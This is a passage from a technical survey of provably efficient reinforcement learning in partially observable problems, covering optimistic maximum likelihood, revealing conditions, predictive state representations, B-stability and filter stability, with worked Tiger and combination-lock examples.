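up to logarithms. Repeating the procedure and testing the results raises the success probability as close to 1 as desired. They describe this as the first guarantee of polynomial sample complexity for a class of POMDPs in which the agent has to explore.

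### Optimistic maximum likelihood

Liu and colleagues keep the optimism but replace the counts with the likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to all the data so far. Their algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), works as follows:

1. Start with all models that have the given numbers of states, actions and observations and satisfy the weakly revealing condition with the given $\alpha$.
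2. Among the remaining models, find the one whose best policy has the highest value.
3. Run that policy for one episode.
4. Add the policy and the resulting sequence of observations and actions to the data.
5. Keep the models from step 1 whose log-likelihood on all the data is within $\beta$ of the maximum, and return to step 2.

With $\beta = 0$, only the models with the highest likelihood would remain. The theorem uses a larger value to allow for chance:

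$$\beta = c\left( H(S^2A + SO) \log(SAOHK) + \log(K/\delta) \right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $H(S^2A + SO)$ is roughly the number of parameters in the model.

Suppose the agent is unsure whether listening in Tiger is right 85% or 65% of the time, and the correct figure is 85%. Two successive growls come from the same side with probability 0.745 if the accuracy is 85% and 0.545 if it is 65%. After 100 episodes with two growls each, the wrong model's log-likelihood is on average about 8.5 lower, so the data are about 5,000 times less probable under that model. If $\beta$ were 20, the algorithm would discard it after about 235 episodes.

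The agent explores optimistically. In the lock with 21 steps and two actions, it starts with more than a million possible models, one for each secret sequence. Each has a best value of 1, so the agent picks one and plays its sequence. In the original lock, a failure rules out only that sequence. In the version that sometimes reveals the state, seeing "failed" at step 3 shows that the first two actions can't both be right. A quarter of the models then have a likelihood of zero, and the agent stops considering them.

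OMLE doesn't compute any operators, which appear only in the proof. This makes it easier to adapt to other classes of problems. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) presents a general version in which the agent can run several exploratory policies based on the optimistic one.

The algorithm needs $S$ and $\alpha$ as inputs. If $\alpha$ is set too high, step 1 may exclude the true model. If it is set too low, the guarantee still holds but requires more episodes.

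### The guarantee

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the regret of OMLE after $k$ episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{S^2 A O}{\alpha^2} \sqrt{k\,(S^2A + SO)} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(H),$$

up to logarithms, for every $k$ up to $K$. The growth with $\sqrt{k}$ is the best possible. OOM-UCB has only a PAC guarantee, so its known regret bound grows with $k^{2/3}$.

Converting the regret bound into a number of episodes squares the factor multiplying $\sqrt{k}$. The table lists the highest power of each quantity in the bounds on the number of episodes needed to reach an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, omitting logarithms. The figures for OOM-UCB include the roughly $HA^2$ episodes in each iteration.

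| Quantity | OOM-UCB | OMLE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Singular value $\alpha$ | $\alpha^{-8}$ | $\alpha^{-4}$ |
| States | $S^6$ | $S^6$ |
| Actions | $A^6$ | $A^3$ |
| Observations | $O^3$ | $O^3$ |
| Steps | $H^5$ | polynomial in $H$ |

Lowering the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65% reduces $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.3, which multiplies the bound for OOM-UCB by about 880 and the bound for OMLE by about 30. Some dependence on $\alpha$ is unavoidable, but the lower bound from the occasionally revealing lock grows only with $1/\alpha$, much more slowly than either upper bound. Later work has improved the rates.

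The bounds are also large for tiny problems. For two states, two observations, three actions, $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the OMLE expression is about 38,000 before the factors for $H$, the logarithms and the constants. The theorem establishes polynomial growth, but its bound isn't a realistic estimate of how many episodes a particular problem needs.

### Why optimistic maximum likelihood works

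Let $\theta^\star$ be the true model, and let $\theta_k$ and $\pi_k$ be the model and policy that the algorithm picks in episode $k$. If the true model is still among the candidates, the value of $\pi_k$ under $\theta_k$ is at least $V^\star$, because the algorithm picks the highest value available. The loss in that episode then satisfies

$$V^\star - V^{\pi_k}(\theta^\star) \;\le\; V^{\pi_k}(\theta_k) - V^{\pi_k}(\theta^\star) \;\le\; H \sum_{\tau} \left| \mathbb{P}_{\theta_k}^{\pi_k}(\tau) - \mathbb{P}_{\theta^\star}^{\pi_k}(\tau) \right|,$$

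where the sum runs over all trajectories $\tau$, the possible sequences of observations and actions in an episode. The agent therefore loses reward only if the chosen model gives wrong predictions about its own policy. The rest of the proof limits how often and by how much this can happen.

The proof first shows that the true model stays among the candidates. For any fixed wrong model, the ratio of its likelihood to the true model's has an expected value of at most 1, because averaging over the true distribution cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of the wrong model's probabilities. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the wrong model's likelihood is at least 1,000 times the true model's is at most one in 1,000. To cover all models at once, Liu and colleagues place a fine grid over the parameters and apply this bound to every grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points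 accounts for the main term of $\beta$. With high probability, the true model's log-likelihood is always within $\beta$ of the maximum.

**Predictions about past policies are accurate.** A model whose predictions differ much from the truth loses likelihood as the data accumulate. For the model chosen in episode $k$, Liu and colleagues derive the bound

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k-1} \left( \sum_{\tau} \left| \mathbb{P}_{\theta_k}^{\pi_t}(\tau) - \mathbb{P}_{\theta^\star}^{\pi_t}(\tau) \right| \right)^2 = O(\beta).$$

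The average prediction error over the earlier policies is thus at most of order $\sqrt{\beta/k}$. This doesn't yet bound the regret, because the loss in episode $k$ depends on the predictions for the new policy $\pi_k$, which may reach situations that no earlier policy reached.

**The number of new errors is limited.** The observable operators connect the old policies with the new one. The error of an estimated operator after a given history is a linear function of the belief at that point, and a belief has only $S$ entries. Without sampling noise, a model that is exactly right for all earlier beliefs is also right for every linear combination of them. It can therefore be wrong only for a belief that isn't such a combination, which can happen at most $S$ times for each operator.

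With noise, the model is only approximately right about the past, so the argument has to bound how its errors add up. Liu and colleagues show that if the total absolute error on past beliefs is at most of order $\sqrt{k}$ in every episode $k$, then the errors on the new beliefs add up to at most about $S\sqrt{k}$. Standard results of this kind start from a stronger bound on squared errors. The proof handles absolute errors with a new version of the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a function can fit all past points closely and still be far off at the next one.

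Converting errors in the predicted trajectories into errors in the operators introduces a factor of $\sqrt{S}/\alpha$, and converting them back introduces another. These two factors are why $\alpha^2$ appears in the regret bound and $\alpha^4$ in the number of episodes.

The proof does not require the learned model to be correct everywhere. If a state is almost impossible to reach, the data contain little information about it, but errors there hardly affect the value of any policy. Recovering the model's parameters is harder. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the parameters by the likelihood gap, but needs further assumptions about the transitions and about how the agent gathers data.

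### The cost of the optimistic step

The main objection to both algorithms is that nobody knows how to carry out the optimistic step efficiently. The naive method lays a grid over the models and plans for each grid point, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters. Researchers often fit such models with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which improves the likelihood step by step. But it can stop at a local maximum, while the proof needs the most favourable model in the whole set.

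A fast planner would remove only part of the difficulty, because it takes one known model as its input. Dobson and colleagues study planning under a Euclidean observability condition, using a proof strategy that ChatGPT suggested. A stronger condition, which requires the observations to preserve a fixed fraction of the $\ell_1$ distance between any two beliefs, allows learning without the optimistic search, but the learner then needs a quasipolynomial rather than polynomial amount of data.

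## Hidden states that show only over several steps, and conditions that unite the classes

The full Tiger problem fails the one-step weakly revealing condition, but two successive signals give more information about the hidden state than one does. A real growl and the next growl come from the same side 74.5% of the time, while a signal generated by a coin flip matches the next growl only half the time. The multi-step condition of Liu and colleagues relies on such patterns, so it can also hold in overcomplete problems.

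### The m-step condition

For a number of steps $m \ge 1$, the $m$-step emission-action matrix at step $h$ has the entries

$$[\mathbb{M}_h]_{(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}),\, s} = \mathbb{P}(o_h, \dots, o_{h+m-1} = \mathbf{o} \mid s_h = s,\; a_h, \dots, a_{h+m-2} = \mathbf{a}).$$

There is one column for each hidden state and one row for each combination of $m$ observations and the $m-1$ actions between them. A POMDP is $m$-step $\alpha$-weakly revealing if

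$$\sigma_S(\mathbb{M}_h) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for } h = 1, \dots, H-m+1.$$

When $m = 1$, this is the earlier condition. The matrix has $O^m A^{m-1}$ rows, so it can have more rows than columns once $m$ is of order $\log S$, even if $O$ is smaller than $S$. Each action sequence contributes a full probability distribution to a column, so the column's entries add up to $A^{m-1}$ and the constant $\alpha$ can exceed 1.

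Liu and colleagues show that only one sequence of $m-1$ actions has to be informative at each step, since the rows for other sequences can only increase the singular values. The informative sequence can differ from step to step, and the learner doesn't need to know it. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an $m$-step revealing problem is also $(m+1)$-step revealing with at least as large a constant, although it measures the constant in a different norm.

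### Two steps in the four-state Tiger

The one-step matrix has rank 2, which is too low for four states. If the agent listens between two signals, the probabilities are:

| Signals | Tiger left, real growl | Tiger right, real growl | Tiger left, coin flip | Tiger right, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| Left, right | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
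| Right, left | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| Right, right | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.075 | 0.425 |

This table has rank 4, and its singular values are about 1.03, 0.80, 0.31 and 0.24. If the agent opens a door between the two signals, the second signal is a coin flip and the rank falls to 2. Adding the rows for both doors to the matrix raises the smallest singular value from 0.238 to 0.243, so nearly all the information comes from listening.

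The smallest singular value corresponds to a direction that shifts belief from the real-growl states to the coin-flip states. The hardest thing to infer from the signals is therefore whether the agent has just heard a real growl or a coin flip, rather than where the tiger is. The only evidence is how often successive signals match, so the condition is sensitive to listening accuracy. If listening is right with probability $0.5 + \delta$, the constant is about $2\delta^2$ for small $\delta$, compared with $2\delta$ for one step with listening only. At 65% accuracy, the constant is only 0.045.

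If each observation and hidden state also includes the last payoff, the agent knows whether its last action was listening. The smallest singular value then rises to 0.49 with listening alone.

### The price of looking ahead

To learn such a problem, the agent has to try the informative actions without knowing which ones they are. Liu and colleagues adapt their optimistic maximum likelihood algorithm (OMLE) by adding random actions. For each $h$ from 0 to $H-m$, the agent follows the optimistic policy for $h$ steps and then acts at random until the end of the episode. If only one sequence of $m-1$ actions is informative, the agent finds it with probability $1/A^{m-1}$. This probability is 1/3 in Tiger with $m = 2$, but 1/10,000 with ten actions and $m = 5$. The bound on the number of episodes is therefore polynomial in $A^m$, as well as in $S$, $O$, $H$, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

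A large $\alpha$ doesn't remove the factor $A^m$. In the combination lock with $m = H$, the columns for "on track" and "failed" differ only in the rows for the secret sequence, but the smallest singular value is still exactly 1, the same as if the agent saw the state directly. So $\alpha$ measures how much the best action sequences reveal, and $A^m$ has to account for the difficulty of finding them.

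Random actions also lose reward, and in Tiger they include opening the tiger's door. The theorem bounds the losses of the optimistic policies. The agent computes these policies but doesn't follow them to the end, so the theorem gives a PAC guarantee but no direct regret bound.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the best upper bounds known in early 2023 with new lower bounds. The table leaves out logarithms and powers of $H$, and assumes that the total reward is at most 1 and that there are at least about $SA$ observations. It also leaves out the option of trying all action sequences, which is faster only when the other bounds are exponentially large.

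| | One step | $m \ge 2$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, upper bound | $\dfrac{S^2 O A}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{S^2 O A^m}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2}$ |
| Episodes, lower bound | $\dfrac{S \sqrt{O} A}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{(S^{1.5} + SA) \sqrt{O} A^{m-1}}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2}$ |
| Regret, upper bound | $\sqrt{\dfrac{S^2 O^2 A}{\alpha^2} K}$ | $\left(\dfrac{S^2 O A^m}{\alpha^2}\right)^{1/3} K^{2/3}$ |
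| Regret, lower bound | $\sqrt{\dfrac{S \sqrt{O} A}{\alpha^2} K}$ | $\left(\dfrac{S \sqrt{O} A^m}{\alpha^2}\right)^{1/3} K^{2/3}$ |

The new lower bounds match the upper bounds in their dependence on $\alpha$. The occasionally revealing lock gave a lower bound of only $1/\alpha$ episodes, while the new bounds are proportional to $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$. The number of episodes needed also grows with the number of observations $O$, at least as fast as $\sqrt{O}$.

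The hard problem behind these bounds has three parts. For $m = 2$ they fit together like this:

1. The agent moves through a visible tree with about $S$ leaves. From one secret leaf, one secret action at one secret step leads to an "on track" state with probability $\varepsilon$. Every other way out of the tree leads to "failed".
2. The agent is then inside a combination lock with blank observations. Only an agent that is on track and enters the whole password gets the high reward.
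3. At any step in the lock, the agent can take a known revealing action. It sees one more symbol and the episode ends without reward. After "failed" the symbol is uniformly distributed over about $O$ possibilities, and after "on track" its distribution is slightly different.

To check one way out of the tree, the agent can guess the password, which takes exponentially many episodes, or use the revealing action and test whether the symbols are uniform. The second method must distinguish a uniform distribution over $O$ symbols from one at total variation distance $\sigma$, which is known to take about $\sqrt{O}/\sigma^2$ samples. Here the agent is on track at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, which shrinks the distance to $\sigma\varepsilon$. With about $SAH$ ways out to check, the total is of order $SAH\sqrt{O}/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$, and $\alpha$ is proportional to $\sigma$.

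The exponent 1.5 on $S$ comes from replacing the single lock with about $S$ parallel locks that share a password but emit different symbols. Testing the locks together is like testing uniformity over $SO$ symbols, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. In fully observed problems, the number of episodes needed grows only linearly with $S$.

### Why regret grows faster

In the hard problem, the revealing action always forfeits the reward, so an agent can't gather information and collect reward in the same episode. The natural strategy is to explore first and then stick with the policy it found. If exploring takes $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and each loses about 1 unit of reward, the total loss over $K$ episodes is roughly $C/\varepsilon^2 + K\varepsilon$, or about $C^{1/3} K^{2/3}$ for the best choice of $\varepsilon$. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm does better in the worst case,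 unless $K$ is so large that trying every password gives a lower total loss. In a one-step revealing problem, every observation is informative whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn while following its best current policy, and regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ is possible. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000 and $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

Many multi-step problems should be easier than this. In Tiger, the optimal policy is to listen before opening a door, so good play already produces informative signals. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest requiring all action sequences to be informative, and leave open whether that would restore the $\sqrt{K}$ rate. The remaining gap in the number of episodes is a factor of about $\sqrt{SO}\,A$. They expect that a better analysis can remove the $A$. Closing the rest of the gap will require a different hard problem or a better algorithm, because a specialised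 algorithm already solves their family of problems at the lower rate in $S$ and $O$.

### Describing a situation by its future

The $m$-step condition still refers to hidden states, and the same process can be described with different sets of hidden states. In Tiger, for example, the two coin-flip states always occur with equal probability, so the model could merge them into one state and pick the tiger's side at random when the agent next acts. The signals and payoffs would have the same probabilities.

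Predictive state representations (PSRs), which Michael Littman and Richard Sutton introduced in 2001, avoid the ambiguity by using only observable quantities. A test is a sequence of future observations together with the actions between them. Its probability is the chance of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests $q_1, \dots, q_n$ is a core set if their probabilities determine those of all other tests linearly. Every test $t$ must have fixed weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ such that, after every history $\tau$,

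$$\mathbb{P}(t \mid \tau) = w_1\, \mathbb{P}(q_1 \mid \tau) + \dots + w_n\, \mathbb{P}(q_n \mid \tau).$$

The list of core-test probabilities is the predictive state, and it replaces the belief. In Tiger with listening only, "left" and "right" as the next growl form a core set. The probability that the next two growls are both on the left is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{left, left} \mid \tau) = 0.8725\, \mathbb{P}(\text{left} \mid \tau) - 0.1275\, \mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid \tau).$$

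After one growl on the left, the next is on the left with probability 0.745, and the formula gives a probability of 0.6175 that the next two are both on the left. The formula's weights are the first row of the observable operator for a growl on the left, which played the same role in the proof for weakly revealing problems.

The PSR rank is the largest number of linearly independent predictive states at any one step. In a POMDP it is at most $S$, because the future depends on the history only through a belief with $S$ entries. It can be smaller, as in the four-state Tiger, which has rank 3 because the coin-flip states never occur separately. PSRs are also more general than POMDPs. *Optimistic MLE* cites a process called the probability clock, which has a finite PSR but cannot be represented over an infinite horizon by any POMDP with finitely many states.

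A PSR with a small core set can still be hard to learn. *Optimistic MLE* gives a family of PSRs with a constant number of observations, actions and core tests in which any algorithm needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes. The difficulty is that the weights on the core tests can be very large. For example, suppose the lock that reveals its state with probability $\alpha$ at each step has an $\alpha$ of one in a million. The chance of a reward after the correct remaining actions is the chance of being on track, which is a million times the chance of seeing "on track" now. Using the current observation as a core test therefore requires a weight of a million, which multiplies any error in the observation's estimated probability by a million.

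### B-stability

A guarantee for PSRs thus needs a limit on how much errors can grow. Chen, Bai and Mei (2022), in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*, state one in terms of the observable operators. For a PSR, the operator $\mathbf{B}_h(o, a)$ turns the predictive state at step $h$ into the probabilities of seeing $o$ and then passing each core test of the next step, given action $a$. Multiplying all the remaining operators gives the probability of a complete future. Let $\mathcal{B}_{H:h}$ be the map from a vector $q$ of core-test values to the list of values for all complete futures:

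$$(\mathcal{B}_{H:h}\, q)(o_h, a_h, \dots, o_H, a_H) = \mathbf{B}_H(o_H, a_H) \cdots \mathbf{B}_h(o_h, a_h)\, q.$$

A PSR is B-stable with constant $\Lambda \ge 1$ if its operators can be chosen such that, for every step $h$ and every vector $q$,

$$\|\mathcal{B}_{H:h}\, q\|_\Pi \le \Lambda\, \|q\|_*.$$

In the proofs, $q$ is usually the difference between two predictive states, so the condition limits how much an error can affect predictions of the whole remaining episode. The norm on the left sums the absolute errors over all futures, weighted by how likely a policy is to take the actions in each, for the policy that makes this sum largest. The norm on the right, $\|q\|_*$, is the larger of two quantities. The first is found by summing the absolute errors within each action sequence, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares of these totals. The second is again a sum for the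 worst policy. $\|q\|_*$ equals the $\ell_1$ norm of the error up to a factor of $\sqrt{U}$, where $U$ is the number of different action sequences in the core tests.

For Tiger with listening only, $\Lambda$ is at most $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ for episodes of any length, because inverting the emission matrix magnifies an error only once, as in the proof for weakly revealing problems. If listening were only 51% accurate, the bound would be 50. In general, an $m$-step revealing POMDP has $\Lambda \le \sqrt{S}/\alpha$. An $m$-step decodable POMDP, in which the last $m$ observations and the actions between them determine the current state, has $\Lambda = 1$.

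### One analysis for several algorithms

Chen, Bai and Mei prove that, up to logarithms, a learner needs at most of order

$$\frac{d\, A\, U\, H^2 \Lambda^2 \log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Here $d$ is the PSR rank and $N$ is the number of models needed to approximate the whole class. For finite POMDPs, $\log N$ is of order $H(S^2A + SO)$. Three algorithms achieve this rate, with small differences:

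- OMLE again picks the most favourable model that fits the data. For each step, the agent follows its policy up to that point, takes one random action, and then tries a random action sequence from the core tests.
- Explorative E2D (Estimation-to-Decisions) keeps a probability distribution over models. It chooses one set of policies to explore with and another to output, so that under every candidate model the output policies either lose little or the exploration reveals that the current estimate is wrong.
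- MOPS (Model-based Optimistic Posterior Sampling) draws a model at random, with a preference for models that fit the data and promise a high value.

The proof follows the one for weakly revealing problems but loses less along the way. It needs the factor $\sqrt{S}/\alpha$ only once instead of twice. It also measures past errors by their squares, which saves a factor of $d$ compared with the argument for absolute errors. Writing $L$ for $\log N$, the rates improve as follows:

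| Class | Best earlier rate | With B-stability |
|---|---|---|
| $m$-step revealing POMDPs | $S^4 A^{6m-4} H^6 L / (\alpha^4 \varepsilon^2)$ | $S^2 A^m H^2 L / (\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2)$ |
| Regular PSRs with constant $\alpha$ | $d^4 A^4 U^9 H^6 \log(NO) / (\alpha^6 \varepsilon^2)$ | $d A U^2 H^2 L / (\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2)$ |

With three actions and $m = 2$, the factor $A^{6m-4}$ is 6,561, while $A^m$ is 9. For decodable problems, the earlier bound depended on the size of a class of value functions, which can grow exponentially with $m$ in the number of observations. The new bound depends instead on the size of the class of models. For finite problems, this gives the first bound that is $A^m$ times a polynomial in the other quantities, which answers a question earlier work had left open.

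The bounds remain large. For a problem with the four-state Tiger's signals and twenty steps, the bound for revealing problems is of order $10^9/\varepsilon^2$ when rewards are scaled to add up to at most 1. None of these algorithms includes a fast method for its optimisation over models.

### Neighbouring conditions

*Optimistic MLE* appeared on the same day as the work on B-stability and contains a very similar condition. A PSR is $\gamma$-well-conditioned if the weights of future tests can magnify an error in the core-test probabilities by at most $1/\gamma$, averaged over the futures that any policy produces. This must hold both for complete futures and for futures made of one step and a core test. B-stability is a slightly weaker condition, since it has no separate requirement for the one-step futures, and it gives better rates. But the bounds in *Optimistic MLE* don't depend on the number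 of observations, so they cover continuous signals such as a sensor reading with Gaussian noise.

*PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022), by Zhan and colleagues, had slightly earlier given a guarantee for regular PSRs, in which some set of histories must lead to predictive states that are clearly different from each other and span all the rest. This condition restricts the past as well as the future, and it can fail in easy problems. Suppose the agent only listens, with 85% accuracy, but after every step the tiger picks a door at random with probability 0.98. Whatever the agent has heard, its prediction for the next growl is between 49% and 51% for each side. The regularity constant is only about 0.01, although each growl is as informative as before and $\Lambda$ is still at most 1.43. Chen, Bai and Mei note that revealing POMDPs can have very poor regularity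 constants, and that decodable ones need an extra assumption to be regular at all.

### Learning values instead of models

All of these methods learn to predict observations. Uehara, Sekhari and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems*, learn only the values of policies. The value of a policy depends on the hidden state, so they replace it with a function of the observation that has the right average. For a policy $\pi$ that uses a memory $z$ of recent observations and actions, a value link function $g$ satisfies

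$$\mathbb{E}[g(z, o) \mid z, s] = V^\pi(z, s)$$

for every memory $z$ and hidden state $s$.

Suppose the agent has just listened in Tiger and the policy is to open the right-hand door. This is worth 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right. The link function has to satisfy

$$0.85\, g(\text{left}) + 0.15\, g(\text{right}) = 10, \qquad 0.15\, g(\text{left}) + 0.85\, g(\text{right}) = -100,$$

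so $g(\text{left}) \approx 33.6$ and $g(\text{right}) \approx -123.6$. Both lie outside the range of the payoffs, but they average to the correct value in each state. At 51% accuracy they would be 2,705 and −2,795, and the agent would need many more samples to estimate the average. In the original lock no such function exists for one step, because both states give the same blank observation but have different values. Futures of several steps can take the place of the single observation, as in the $m$-step revealing condition.

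A correct link function passes a test that involves no hidden states. On average, its value at one step equals the reward plus its value at the next step, whichever policy brought the agent there. For an incorrect candidate, the average error depends on the policy that collected the data. A problem is in the PO-bilinear class with rank $d$ if this error is always an inner product of two $d$-dimensional vectors, one depending on the candidate and the other on the data-collecting policy. An incorrect candidate that passes the test for enough different policies must then pass it for all of them, much as a POMDP model can have errors on only $S$ independent beliefs. The algorithm repeatedly picks the policy and link function with the highest predicted value among those that have passed so far, then collects data with that policy.

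The guarantee compares the result with the best policy of a given memory length $\ell$ rather than the best policy overall. For POMDPs whose transition matrix has rank $d$, the number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{d^2 H^6 A^{2+\ell} \log |\mathcal{M}|}{\sigma_1^2\, \varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidate models and $\sigma_1$ is the smallest factor by which the emission matrix scales $\ell_1$ length. It doesn't depend directly on the number of states or observations. To come close to the best policy overall, $\ell$ must be of order $\sigma_1^{-4} \log(dH/\varepsilon)$, which makes the bound quasipolynomial. The factor $\sigma_1^{-4}$ is about 4 for listening at 85% accuracy and 123 at 65%.

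The value-based approach also covers linear–quadratic–Gaussian control, a standard engineering model with a vector-valued state that moves linearly, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. In this model, the approach can compete with the best policy overall with only polynomial complexity, because the values are quadratic functions of the history and have few parameters even when the memory is as long as the episode.

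| Class | B-stable PSRs | Well-conditioned PSRs | Regular PSRs | PO-bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$-step revealing POMDPs | Yes, $\Lambda \le \sqrt{S}/\alpha$ | Yes | Yes, but sometimes with a very poor constant | Yes |
| $m$-step decodable POMDPs | Yes, $\Lambda = 1$ | Yes | Only with an extra assumption | Yes |
| Regular PSRs with constant $\alpha$ | Yes, $\Lambda \le \sqrt{U}/\alpha$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
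| Observable POMDPs with continuous signals | After an extension of the definition | Yes | No | Those with suitable features |
| Linear–quadratic–Gaussian control | No, it has continuous actions | No, for the same reason | No | Yes |
| Latent MDPs | Those that are revealing | Those that are revealing | Those that are revealing, with the same caveat | Unclear, according to Uehara and colleagues |

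### Explanation or restatement

A condition like B-stability may only name what the proofs need without explaining why these problems are learnable, and the lock supports this view. If the only action sequence in the core tests is the secret sequence of remaining actions, the chances of ending on track and of ending in failure determine every other prediction, and the lock is B-stable with $\Lambda = 1$ and $U = 1$. The theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the learner knows the core tests and that all candidate models share them. A set that works for every possible secret has to include all $A^{H-1}$ sequences. Every finite POMDP is B-stable with $\Lambda = 1$ if the core tests are all the complete futures, but the bound is then exponential in $H$. So the condition excludes hard problems only when combined with a short list of known tests, and it gives no method for finding that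 list.

The most general requirement in *Optimistic MLE* comes even closer to restating a proof. It is that whenever the chosen models predict the past policies well, their total error on the new policies is small, which is the step that completes the regret bound for weakly revealing problems. Anyone applying the requirement to a new class still has to prove that the class satisfies it.

But the unified conditions have produced results that the separate analyses hadn't, including the better rates and the polynomial bound for finite decodable problems. They also show that in both revealing and decodable problems, a short experiment determines the rest of the future without magnifying errors much. The exponential lower bound for PSRs shows that a small rank or a small core set isn't enough to explain why these problems can be learned efficiently.

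The explanation covers why the known methods succeed, but not which problems are learnable. If the lock gave the same reward in both states, any policy would be optimal and there would be nothing to learn. A PSR of the lock would still need the same long core tests, because it has to predict every observation, including those that don't affect the reward. A value link function would be trivial to find, since both states would have the same value.

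## Problems in which old history can be forgotten

Under a slightly different condition on the observations, an agent can plan and learn in quasipolynomial time without the optimistic search over models. Recent observations then soon outweigh the agent's earlier beliefs, so the agent can act well using only a short window of its history.

### γ-observability

A POMDP is $\gamma$-observable, for a number $\gamma > 0$, if any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ satisfy

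$$\|\mathbb{O}_h b - \mathbb{O}_h b'\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \|b - b'\|_1$$

at every step $h$. The parameter comes from Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*. It is 1 if the agent sees the state and 0 if the agent sees nothing. Even-Dar and colleagues studied an agent that tracks a hidden state with a slightly wrong model or an unknown starting belief, and used the parameter to limit how far its errors can build up. In control theory, "observability" has a different meaning, namely that a series of outputs determines the state.

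The idea is the same as in the weakly revealing condition, but with $\ell_1$ distance instead of Euclidean distance. Listening in Tiger has $\gamma = \alpha = 0.7$. But converting between the two distances can lose a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, so a problem with 100 states and $\alpha = 0.5$ is only guaranteed to have $\gamma \ge 0.05$. Since $1/\gamma$ appears in the exponent of the bounds below, this loss makes the guaranteed planning time exponential in $S$, as Dobson and colleagues point out.

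Some problems have a much larger constant when distance is measured in $\ell_1$. In the earlier example with two sets of 5,000 pictures, $\alpha$ is about 0.014, but $\gamma$ is 1 because the sets don't overlap. A small amount of noise in the pictures, as in a perturbed block MDP, leaves $\gamma$ close to 1.

The combination lock and every overcomplete problem, including the four-state version of Tiger, have $\gamma = 0$. Like the weakly revealing condition, $\gamma$-observability does not restrict the transitions. It is harder to check, however, because computing the largest $\gamma$ that holds for a given emission matrix is NP-hard in the worst case.

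### Two observers of the same tiger

Suppose two observers listen to the same growls while the tiger stays behind the left-hand door. The first starts with a belief of 0.99 that it is on the left, and the second with a belief of 0.01. Their log-odds, the natural logarithm of $b(\text{left})/b(\text{right})$, start at 4.6 and −4.6.

A growl on the left adds $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ to both log-odds, and a growl on the right subtracts the same amount. The expected gain per growl is therefore $0.7 \times 1.73 \approx 1.21$. After ten growls, the second observer's log-odds have risen on average from −4.6 to about 7.5, which is a belief above 0.999. The gap of 9.2 between the two log-odds never changes, but both observers are now nearly certain of the same side, so their probabilities almost agree.

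An unlucky series of growls can delay agreement between the two observers. In about 82% of cases, at most two of the ten growls are on the wrong side, and the observers' beliefs then differ by no more than 0.003. In about 5% of cases, at least four are wrong, and the observers still disagree strongly. Averaged over all cases, their beliefs differ by about 0.05 after ten growls and 0.0015 after twenty.

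Old history is forgotten only on average, because a single observation can move two observers' beliefs further apart. If one observer starts at 0.99 and another at 0.5, a growl on the right moves them to 0.95 and 0.15, which widens the gap from 0.49 to 0.80.

Forgetting is slower when the growls are less informative. At 51% accuracy, the expected gain is 0.0008 per growl, so the observers need about 15,000 growls to gather as much evidence as they would from ten at 85%. For weak signals, the gain is proportional to $\gamma^2$.

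### How much history is enough

This effect, in which the influence of the Bayes filter's starting belief fades over time, is generally called filter stability. An agent can use it by discarding everything older than $L$ steps, guessing a belief $\mathcal{D}$ for the state $L$ steps ago, and running the filter on the actions and observations since then. Let $\hat b_h$ be the resulting belief and $b_h$ the exact one.

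The guess must not come too close to ruling out a state that is actually likely, because the filter multiplies probabilities and can never raise one from zero. Suppose the exact belief at the start of the window never gives any state more than $1/\phi$ times the probability that $\mathcal{D}$ gives it. For a uniform guess over $S$ states, $\phi = 1/S$ is always small enough. Golowich and colleagues state the result, from their earlier paper on planning, as follows. If a POMDP is $\gamma$-observable and

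$$L \ge C \min\left\{ \frac{\log(1/(\eta\phi))}{\gamma^4},\; \frac{\log(1/(\eta\phi))\, \log(\log(1/\phi)/\eta)}{\gamma^2} \right\}$$

for a constant $C$, then under every policy

$$\mathbb{E}\, \|b_h - \hat b_h\|_1 \le \eta.$$

The window length grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision $1/\eta$, and it doesn't depend on how long the episode has lasted.

The proof measures the disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

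$$D(b \,\|\, \hat b) = \sum_s b(s) \ln \frac{b(s)}{\hat b(s)}.$$

At the start of the window, the divergence is at most $\ln(1/\phi)$. A transition can't increase it, since both beliefs pass through the same random process. An observation reduces it on average by exactly the divergence between the two predicted observation distributions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard link between divergence and $\ell_1$ distance, then gives

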